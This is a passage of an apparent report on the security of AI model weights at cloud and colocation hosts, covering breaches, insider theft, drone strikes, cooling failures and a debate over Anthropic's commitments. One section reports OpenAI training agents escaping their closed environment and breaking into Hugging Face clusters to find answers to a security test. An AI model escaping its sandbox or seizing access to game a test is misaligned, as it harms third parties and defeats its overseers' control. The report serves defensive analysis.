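Accounts differ on how much customers lost. Faisal writes that the content of services on the affected servers "had been exposed", but a Chinese report, 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), says only that it was at risk. I favor the weaker version for now, because contact with an outside address doesn't prove that anyone copied anything.

NHN Cloud stresses that it has confirmed no leak of personal information. This offers little reassurance to a customer with a model to protect, because weights aren't normally personal information. A company could truthfully make the same statement after a complete model had leaked.

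### Stolen keys and access

Nvidia runs a cloud service called Brev, which developers use to set up and reach machines with GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes a notice that Nvidia sent to customers about unauthorized activity between October 4 and October 20, 2026. The intruder may have obtained *SSH keys*, credentials that let someone log in to a remote machine without exploiting a software flaw. Nvidia replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse.

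The failure was in the management plane. It is unknown whether any customer kept valuable weights on those machines. If any did, the weights' safety depended on the intruder never getting the keys or not using them during those 16 days. Engineers who run a service like Brev can reduce the risk by issuing keys that expire within hours and raising an alarm when someone uses one from an unfamiliar place. Customers can do little, since Brev set up the keys.

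Brev was one of several AI clouds with security problems that autumn. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out GPUs, and Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. The Fireworks breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The paper also argues that Anthropic has made neoclouds and firms like Fireworks more attractive targets by making it harder to train imitations of Claude on its answers. A competitor who can no longer collect those answers from Anthropic might try to take something from a hosting company instead.

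Many thieves only want to use a model, and for them stealing credentials for a cloud-hosted model is much easier than stealing its weights, though the developer can still cut off the account. Criminals buy and sell these credentials in underground markets and use them to run models at the account holder's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

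### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores models and datasets for much of the AI industry, to find the answers to a security test they were working on. The agents ran on a new model that OpenAI was training, and they were supposed to work in a closed environment. They got out to the internet through flaws in the server that supplied them with software packages.

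Nanos and colleagues put together a timeline from both companies' accounts. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 9 and had administrator rights on several of its clusters by July 11. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13. On July 19, OpenAI noticed that something was wrong. By the time it warned Hugging Face about some exposed credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

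OpenAI also had an earlier warning. Agents had first reached the internet in late May, and OpenAI discovered the activity on July 4. It fixed the flaws and restarted training, but four days later the agents had found another way to coordinate.

Both companies' security staff could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's engineers could have built a more secure closed environment. Hugging Face's affected cluster lacked a standard rule that rejects containers requesting dangerous privileges. Although it lacked this rule, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents were looking for test answers, but an attacker with administrator rights on several clusters could have searched for private models.

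### A state actor inside Microsoft

The hosts discussed so far are all smaller than a hyperscaler or, in Brev's case, a small part of a chipmaker. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into the email service of Microsoft, which is a hyperscaler. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

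The group had obtained a *signing key* that Microsoft created in 2016 and used to authenticate people with consumer accounts. A flaw let the group also use the key to forge logins for business and government accounts. The group read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The State Department spotted the intrusion and told Microsoft.

The group stole email rather than model weights, and did so before most of today's AI clusters existed. But a key that a host uses to confirm identities would be just as useful for reaching storage or servers that hold a model. The board couldn't say how the group got the key, because Microsoft didn't know.

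The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, even though a capable state was behind it. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage, and hadn't built an automatic one. Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Automating key replacement would have seemed unimportant before the intrusion, but it would have made the seven-year-old key useless to the intruders.

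### Who could have prevented each case

The table puts the cases side by side. The last column is a judgment about whose work would most directly have stopped the intruder.

| Case | Layer that failed | Were weights exposed? | Who noticed | Most useful preventive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis tests (2026) | Networks, containers, management plane | No known theft; possible on the worst cloud | Outside testers | Maintenance and settings at the provider |
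| Nvidia container flaw (2025) | Containers | Possible on shared machines | Wiz | Code review at Nvidia, then updates at the provider |
| Brev (2026) | Management plane | Unknown | Nvidia | Control of login keys at Nvidia |
| NHN Cloud (2026) | GPU driver, then hypervisor | Unknown | NHN Cloud | Updates at NHN Cloud or driver security at Nvidia |
| Hugging Face (2026) | OpenAI's closed environment, then container management | Unknown; the agents wanted test answers | Hugging Face | Isolation at OpenAI, stricter settings at Hugging Face |
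| Microsoft (2023) | Login system | No, the target was email | US State Department | Automatic replacement of keys at Microsoft |

Nearly all of the work listed in the last column is for a host or a chipmaker, partly because the cases come from hosts and chipmakers. The table therefore can't show that AI companies have less to fix.

Very little of the security work is unusual. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about a wider group of attacks. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said these were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

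That supports hiring people to do the basics well. But the agency counted only the attacks it saw, across all kinds of organizations, and might have missed a state's best operations. Installing every update also wouldn't protect a provider from a new flaw in a GPU driver, which may be what NHN Cloud faced.

The other reservation is that providers now have to apply good practice faster. Only a handful of the neoclouds that Nanos and colleagues tested followed security announcements automatically. Most of the others installed updates monthly or less often. On a monthly schedule, a server stays vulnerable for an average of about two weeks after a fix comes out, and for up to a month. The SemiAnalysis testers needed an afternoon to turn public information into a working attack.

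AI's overall effect on security is less clear. In August, Nanos and colleagues looked for a jump in reported flaws in the software that AI clouds use, and found no clear effect of AI in most of the statistics. By the end of November, SemiAnalysis was comparing the situation to the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. Much of its alarm was about encryption, but it also listed the recent breaches at AI hosts.

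### What companies don't disclose

Nanos and colleagues don't name any provider whose isolation they broke, though the providers had all fixed the flaws or confirmed fixes by publication. Security researchers often withhold names until a flaw is fixed, to avoid directing attackers to it, but that reason is weaker here. SemiAnalysis also relies on providers to lend it clusters, and would presumably get fewer if it embarrassed them.

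A customer reading the article can't tell whether its host was the one with the two-year-old software, so it has to ask. An AI company spending billions can demand an answer and the right to run its own tests, but a university or a startup probably can't.

Cloud providers have an interest in keeping security flaws quiet. SemiAnalysis reported in an earlier edition that it could see other customers' machines on one cloud. The provider's marketing team, worried about the brand, twice asked it to remove or reword the sentence and said engineers had since corrected the keys. SemiAnalysis corrected a date but kept the finding.

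Even an honest notice covers only what the company detected and decided to report. Brev's customers learned about the activity after it was over. NHN Cloud reported on personal information, which is what privacy regulators ask about. This group of public accounts includes no report of a thief copying a frontier model from a host. That is some evidence that no such theft happened, since a stolen model might turn up for sale or in a competitor's product, but it is weaker evidence when the most likely thief is a state that would use the copy in secret.

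Selective disclosure also distorts which firms look weak. A provider that invites testers, keeps good logs and publishes its breaches will have a longer public record of security problems than one that does none of these. NHN Cloud told its customers within about a week of the first intrusion attempt, but a provider that never noticed such an attempt would still have a clean reputation because it would have nothing to disclose.

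### Whether neoclouds are weaker than hyperscalers

There isn't enough public information to compare how often the two kinds of cloud get broken into. That would require running the same tests on similar clusters and publishing the results for each provider. SemiAnalysis has come closest, but it hasn't released failure rates, and its overall ranking covers much more than security. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that the first edition, in 2025, put Microsoft's Azure in the second tier, Amazon in the third alongside Lambda, and Google in the fourth. Google's lower ranking doesn't mean its security was worse than Lambda's.

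Microsoft and Google pay outside researchers six-figure sums for reporting the most serious flaws. Amazon publishes rules for reporting flaws and protects researchers who follow them, though Nanos and colleagues complain that it is stingy with rewards. The only neocloud they knew of that paid for reports was Together AI, and the others offered at most a contact address. In the 2025 ranking, some of the weakest small providers didn't even have SOC 2 or ISO 27001 security certificates.

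Hyperscalers also fail basic checks. One Azure cluster that SemiAnalysis examined ran an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version, while another Azure environment passed the checks on its container software. In one comparison, an unnamed provider near the bottom of the ranking failed all four checks, all of which Azure passed. I think that a typical neocloud is probably weaker than a typical hyperscaler on routine maintenance, and that there is no published evidence on how the best neoclouds compare.

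A security failure at a hyperscaler may harm more customers than one at a smaller provider. Attackers used one stolen Microsoft key to get into accounts at 22 organizations. The mistakes SemiAnalysis found each affected only one provider's customers, and sometimes only one cluster. A frontier company that spreads its work across several hosts loses some of the benefit of this narrower reach, since a thief can pick the weakest host.

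The gaps at neoclouds are also job opportunities. Omdia, a research firm, found that 43% of the 50 neoclouds it studied were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps, according to BizTechReports (2026). The figure combines the two professions, so it's unclear how many of those firms lacked security staff. A new hire could do a lot of good at a provider that updates its servers once a month, but would protect frontier AI only if a frontier company rents servers there.

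## Cases of insider theft, physical attack and facility failure

Installing security updates promptly protects a cloud's servers from hackers, but not from a dishonest employee or a fire. The building's operator, which for many AI clusters is a colocation company, has to provide part of the protection against insiders and physical damage.

### What the operator controls

A colocation operator leases out whole halls or puts each customer's racks in a *cage*, a fenced area of a shared hall. The customer may be a cloud provider such as Lambda or an AI company that owns its servers. The table shows a typical division of duties, though contracts vary.

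| Area | Operator's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Guards, doors, identity checks, escorts for visitors | Deciding which of its people may come in |
| Cages and racks | Building the cage, holding spare keys, filming the corridors | Adding its own locks and cameras inside |
| Repairs | Lending technicians on request | Saying which machine to open, and checking it afterward |
| Old disks | Controlling what leaves the building | Encrypting, wiping and destroying them |
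| Power | Grid connection, batteries, generators | Saving work before the batteries run out |
| Cooling | Chillers, pumps, pipes up to the rack | Slowing or stopping hot machines |
| Building controls | Running and securing the computers that operate all this equipment | Asking for audits |
| Data | Usually none | Logins, encryption keys, backups in other places |

Guards are most useful against theft and hardware tampering. Encrypted disks are useless to a burglar, so guards and escorts matter less for preventing disk theft than for keeping people from attaching devices to running servers, as in the TEE.fail attack.

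Facility engineers, who run the power and cooling, mainly prevent loss of service. They have less influence over sabotage of a training run, because cutting the power mostly delays the run. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, a power cut destroys half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. Changing what a model learns requires access to the software, the data or the hardware.

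The clearest public case of sabotaged training was carried out through software access, so guards and facility engineers could have done little about it. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. It called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

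Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He had legitimate access to confidential designs because he worked on software for the GPUs in Google's AI data centers, which serve both its own models and its cloud customers.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had guards, cameras at most entrances, floors restricted to certain badge holders, and a system that monitored certain files leaving the network. Google also compared door records with logins and raised an alarm if someone badged in at one place while logging in from another.

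Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This got them past the monitoring system, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He did this from May 2022 to May 2023 and took more than 1,000 files. During the same period, a Chinese startup offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he then founded his own company in Shanghai. A document from the company he founded said it only had "to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

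The indictment describes how Google caught him:

- **December 2, 2023:** Ding uploaded more files from China, and this time Google noticed.
- **December 8:** He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.
- **December 26:** He resigned. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing.
- **December 29:** Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It suspended his access, searched his past activity, and found the earlier uploads.

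Google then checked its camera footage, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when Ding was in China. Ding had asked the colleague to do this. The scans could have set off the location alarm if Ding was also logging in from China, but the indictment doesn't record whether they did.

Google's logs had held evidence of the first uploads for about 19 months. In the three weeks after the first interview, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement. Google could have prevented the download by searching his full history on December 8.

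In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

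Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

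The trade secrets in the case were designs for Google's TPUs, GPU systems and network cards, and for the software that runs thousands of chips as one machine. They didn't include model weights, and Ding's method wouldn't have worked for weights. The prosecution's evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, or around 6 megabytes as plain text. Sending that much would take 48 seconds even under a strict cap of 1 megabit per second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is more than 100,000 times larger than that text.

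The case is therefore more relevant to the theft of designs. Designs are mainly useful to a competitor, but a plan of the management software would also help someone trying to break into the cluster.

Prosecutors have brought two other cases against insiders this year, and the available reports describe both only as accusations. In February they charged two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's phones, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). In October they charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a judge kept him in custody after prosecutors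 cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia".

### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* calls this possibly the first time anyone has targeted data centers in a war. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military.

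Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck one site and caused "sparks and fire". About 60 of its services in the region were down that day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Later counts exceeded 109 services.

The emergency response caused some of the damage and downtime. Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* reports that firefighters cut the power to the burning site and shut off its generators. Backup power doesn't help when firefighters have to shut it off to make a building safe. Water from the fire suppression then damaged more equipment.

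Amazon divides each region into *availability zones*, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard recovery plans failed. Customers were responsible for keeping their own backups farther away.

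Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) says Amazon didn't confirm whether the drones had caused direct damage. By September, Amazon was describing damage to several zones in Bahrain, which was more than its services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

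Amazon also told customers in September that it couldn't restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon is replacing the equipment but has given no date for restoring service. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

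There is no public sign that an AI company lost a frontier model in the strikes. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but hasn't said whether the attacks affected it. An AI company could protect its weights from such a strike by keeping an encrypted copy on another continent. This costs very little compared with retraining the model, but the company has to guard each extra copy. Accelerators are harder to replace, so a company that loses a large data center could be short of computing power for months.

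Guards can't stop a military drone, so more of them would not have changed the outcome in the Gulf. Operators can do more by choosing safer sites, separating halls so that a fire stays in one, and planning who may enter a wrecked building. Firefighters and salvage crews have to get in quickly, probably without the usual checks, and would have access to racks full of disks.

Guards and fences are better suited to stopping individual attackers. In April 2026 police accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Authorities quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) said the man had written about AI's danger to humanity and traveled from Texas to kill Altman. A data center doesn't house a famous person who might attract such an attack, but it is much easier to find than most people's homes.

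### Power, cooling and building controls

Data centers also fail without an attacker. In August 2023 a dip in grid voltage tripped the chillers at a Microsoft data center near Sydney, and Microsoft had to shut down servers as the halls heated up. In its review, Microsoft said that the night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time, and that it had temporarily increased the team to seven.

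In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago stopped trading on CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours. CME had sold the building to the colocation operator CyrusOne years earlier and leased space in it. CyrusOne was responsible for the chillers, but CME was responsible for deciding when to switch to its backup site. It expected a short outage and didn't switch.

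A frontier training run could probably resume from a checkpoint after either failure, because overheating chips slow down and switch off before they melt. A public service needs enough spare machines elsewhere to stay available.

Intruders have also targeted operators' own computers. The security firm Resecurity reported in 2023 that hackers had stolen customer logins from two large Asian colocation companies, GDS and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. Both companies said their customers' computer systems and data were not at risk. But customers often use such accounts to register visitors and request repairs, so an intruder with the right login might be able to add a name to the list that guards check at the door.

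No public case confirms that anyone has overheated an AI cluster or cut its power by breaking into the building controls, though there have been warnings about such attacks. The danger is credible because hackers have sabotaged other industrial systems this way. In 2015, they took over control computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers.

### Hardware tampering

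Evidence of tampered servers is also weak. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on circuit boards made by Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

Tampering with equipment on its way to a customer is better documented. A document leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed hidden devices and sent the shipments on. Other states presumably do the same. But there is no confirmed case involving an AI cluster, and researchers who have built interposers attached them to their own machines.

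It is hard to say how much inspecting servers for hidden devices is worth. An operator can estimate the cost of a drone strike or an outage, but a well-hidden device leaves no incident to count. The lack of confirmed cases would be more reassuring if many hosting companies regularly opened servers and compared the boards with a known-good one.

### Whether stricter rules would have helped

The SL5 draft relies heavily on vetted staff, two-person rules and shielded rooms. The table gives a judgment of how each measure would have affected these cases.

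| Case | Repeated vetting | Two-person rule | Shielded room | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Possibly | Little | None | A full log search at the first alarm |
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Unclear | Possibly, if nobody could be in the room alone | Only if it transmitted | Regular searches |
| ByteDance intern | Unlikely | Yes, if a colleague had to approve changes | None | Tighter limits on interns' access |
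| Gulf strikes | None | None | None | Backups in another region |
| Microsoft and CME cooling failures | None | None | None | More staff on site, an earlier switch to backups |
| Stolen colocation logins | None | Possibly, if adding a visitor took two approvals | None | Stronger logins |

Vetting at hiring would almost certainly have missed Ding, because the job offer from China came three years later. Regular rechecks might have turned up his undeclared company. A two-person rule suits rare actions, such as opening a server that holds weights, better than routine ones, such as reading design documents. It also depends on the second person being willing to object. A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him on three different days, perhaps without knowing why. RAND's SL4 benchmark addresses this risk by requiring further approval even when two people are present.

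The three measures are mainly meant to guard against a technician secretly attaching a device to a server. None of these cases involved that, so they are a poor test of the measures. But they show that the measures don't address much of what goes wrong in data centers.

The usual objection to such rules is cost. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping a pair on duty takes ten. Assuming each person costs $150,000 a year, including overhead, each pair on duty costs $1.5 million a year. Ten pairs at the Texas site would cost $150 million over ten years, or about 0.4% of the $35 billion that Anthropic will reportedly pay Lambda. A small colocation operator might not be able to afford this, but a frontier AI company could easily pay for it in the lease.

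Finding enough cleared technicians is hard because clearing each one can take months and a large cluster needs constant repairs. Operators can keep more spare servers, so that a training run moves to a healthy machine while the broken one waits for repair. Technicians can also remove whole servers and repair them in a separate room, where someone inspects each one before it goes back. That room needs the same protection as the data hall.

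Escorts need more technical training than guards usually get, because one who can't tell an interposer from an ordinary memory module adds little protection. Strict vetting can also shrink an already small pool of candidates, especially if employers treat foreign nationality as a warning sign. Checking conduct is fairer and probably more useful. Google already had rules about outside work and working from abroad, and the indictment alleges that Ding broke both.

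Shielded rooms are the hardest of the three to justify at most sites. No one is publicly known to have stolen a model through radio leaks or a hidden transmitter. A state might still try, so the measure belongs in a standard for SL5. An operator working toward SL3 would probably gain more security from a larger night shift and careful inspection of repaired servers.

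## Whether an AI company can be more secure than its host

Guards, escorts and inspections protect a model better from a dishonest technician than from the host's management, which employs the guards. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its models from a host's management and was probably breaking that promise. Two people from Anthropic replied. Neither side produced a contract or a test result, but the exchange helps clarify what an AI company can promise about computers it does not own.

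### Habryka's argument

Anthropic made the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, which required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

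Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers the company aimed to protect against, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, and insiders without access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

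1. An AI company's weights are at most as safe as its hosts keep them.
2. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers belonging to those three companies, judging by how many cloud regions offer Claude.
4. An executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access. Staff could alter the entry logs, or send a new copy of Claude to a machine that the team controls.
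5. With that access, a competent team could read the weights from a running server.
6. Anthropic was therefore probably violating its policy.

Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have cameras in the data halls or entry logs that the host couldn't alter. For the fifth step, he relied partly on the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about protecting weights from a host. Most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centers, so he inferred that Anthropic's hosts didn't follow them all. His guess is reasonable, but a large customer may get protections that ordinary customers don't.

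Habryka's main concern was whether the policy meant anything. He didn't think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless. He wasn't even sure that strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world, since companies might race less if competitors could steal the results.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it deployed its models. Clinton said it had made no exceptions for the hosts that Habryka named, but he wouldn't discuss specific partnerships.

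His answer is consistent with the ASL-3 report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls. These include audit logs, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model. These controls make it harder for a single administrator to steal a model, but they are weaker if an executive orders the theft, because the host's staff operate them.

Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied by email that a May 2025 revision of the policy had already addressed the concern. That revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the revision a minor change to a footnote.

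Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said the threat was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at its 2025 level. He was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought this kind of theft would add little to the danger from them. He has a good point, because a company that stole Claude to improve its own models would probably keep the copy secret. But Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would protect against.

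### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that could include a technician who repairs Amazon's servers. Habryka thought this reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100.

Karnofsky then said he had meant people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy had used different words. He thought most of these people worked at Anthropic. The distinction matters because a host can let someone repair a server without letting them read the model on it.

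Under Karnofsky's definition, such a technician is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised to protect against them. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was doing so, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka replied that the clarification made his original argument relevant again, since few data-center managers or executives would have authorized access to the weights.

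The table shows whom each of them thought the promise covered.

| Possible thief | Habryka | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with authorized access to the weights | Not covered | Not covered |
| Host's technician with access only to the server | Covered | Covered |
| Team acting for one of the host's executives | Covered, as corporate espionage | Not covered at first; unclear after he defined "insider" |

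The policy's wording favors Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees". It also justified the May 2025 change partly by saying that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. Neither phrase naturally describes another company's staff.

It's harder to judge whether Anthropic broke its promise, because that depends on protections the company won't describe. Habryka showed that the promise was unclear and that outsiders couldn't check it, but not that a host could have taken the weights.

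Another commenter raised a problem that remains under either definition. Criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company with weak protection against its most privileged employees may also have weak protection against criminals, whom Anthropic had promised to stop. Weak protection against a host's administrators carries the same risk.

### When the host is also a competitor

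Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft. He also guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He didn't calculate either figure from data. The year has passed with no publicly known attempt, but this is only weak evidence about his estimate, because he already thought an attempt unlikely and a successful thief would try to keep the theft secret.

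He also described a situation in which theft might be profitable. If 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, the theft would be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, Microsoft would break even if getting caught cost it about 30% of its value.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who debated Habryka on Twitter, objected that executives wouldn't make this calculation because they could go to prison. Habryka replied that executives sometimes commit crimes under pressure, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The comparison is limited because a cloud provider caught stealing from one customer could lose many others, and because all three of these companies have invested in Anthropic.

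Habryka's argument also applies to SpaceX, a competitor that has since become one of Anthropic's hosts. There is no public evidence that SpaceX or any other host has tried to steal Claude.

A host can also learn about a customer that competes with it without stealing a model. It knows how many chips the customer rents, and can measure how much power the chips use and how much data they send. It might use these figures to estimate when a training run began or how quickly sales were growing. Encrypting the weights doesn't hide any of this. The usual protection is a contract that forbids the host's cloud business from sharing this information with its own AI team, but the customer would have trouble checking that the host complies.

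Renting from a neocloud that doesn't build frontier models reduces this conflict of interest. But a typical neocloud is probably worse at routine maintenance, so the AI company may be trading a small risk of theft by the host for a larger risk of a break-in by someone else. On the public evidence, break-ins are the more pressing problem, since several have been confirmed at AI clouds and there is no known case of a host stealing a customer's model.

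### How far encryption can help

Habryka's first premise is correct if anyone who controls a host's machines can read the weights. Using several hosts then increases the risk of theft, since a thief needs to succeed at only one of them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights have a 5% chance per year of leaking through the AI company and a 2% chance of leaking through each of four hosts. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98⁴, or about 12%. Perfect security at the AI company would reduce it to about 8%, while perfect security at all four hosts would reduce it to 5%.

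Encryption can make an AI company less dependent on its host's internal security if the company releases the decryption key only after attestation and a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights while the model runs. This still requires the hardware to be secure.

One commenter defended the hosts by citing Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed to lock out Amazon's own staff. The commenter said Habryka had confused being near a server with having access to its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team could get unencrypted weights out of a typical rack running Claude.

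Nitro is good evidence against the idea that any Amazon technician could take the weights. It is weaker evidence that Amazon as a company could not, because Amazon's leadership could in principle order a new version that gave staff access. That would require the cooperation of several engineers, any of whom might refuse or report the order.

Google's TPUs in Google's own data centers raise the same problem. An independent chipmaker helps, because the host then has to defeat another company's design. But TEE.fail defeated such designs with cheap equipment and physical access to a server, and a host has as much physical access as it wants.

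An AI company can be more secure than its host against hackers and individual employees of the host, if it keeps control of the encryption keys. Current hardware can't guarantee this protection against a host whose leadership decides to steal the model.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but does not guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

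The new policy has no separate clause about cloud hosts. The closest provision requires the official responsible for the policy to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. During the 2025 exchange, Karnofsky had said that he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the disputed language, and that so much detail was probably a mistake. Anthropic removed the detailed list of attackers and never defined "insider" more clearly. The new policy is more flexible, but it gives outsiders even less to check a host against.

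Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. This would require a lot from hosts. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic says developers under a credible shared safety regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This recommendation would cover hosts that are also competitors, so if Google and Anthropic were both part of such a regime, Anthropic wouldn't have to defend its weights against Google. A competitor would still have a commercial reason to steal weights, so Anthropic seems to be relying on the regime to make stolen weights less dangerous.

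Most of the security work in Anthropic's public roadmap is on its own systems. By July 2027, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of improvements to make those systems harder to break into. It also has two experimental projects, one on "provable inference" and one on a mock secure research environment. Provable inference presumably means proving what a machine computed, which could help a customer check a host's machines.

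In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its experimental projects from May 15 to September 30 to work on the other improvements first. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The draft SL5 standard depends on such networks, so those doubts are a bad sign for the standard's schedule.

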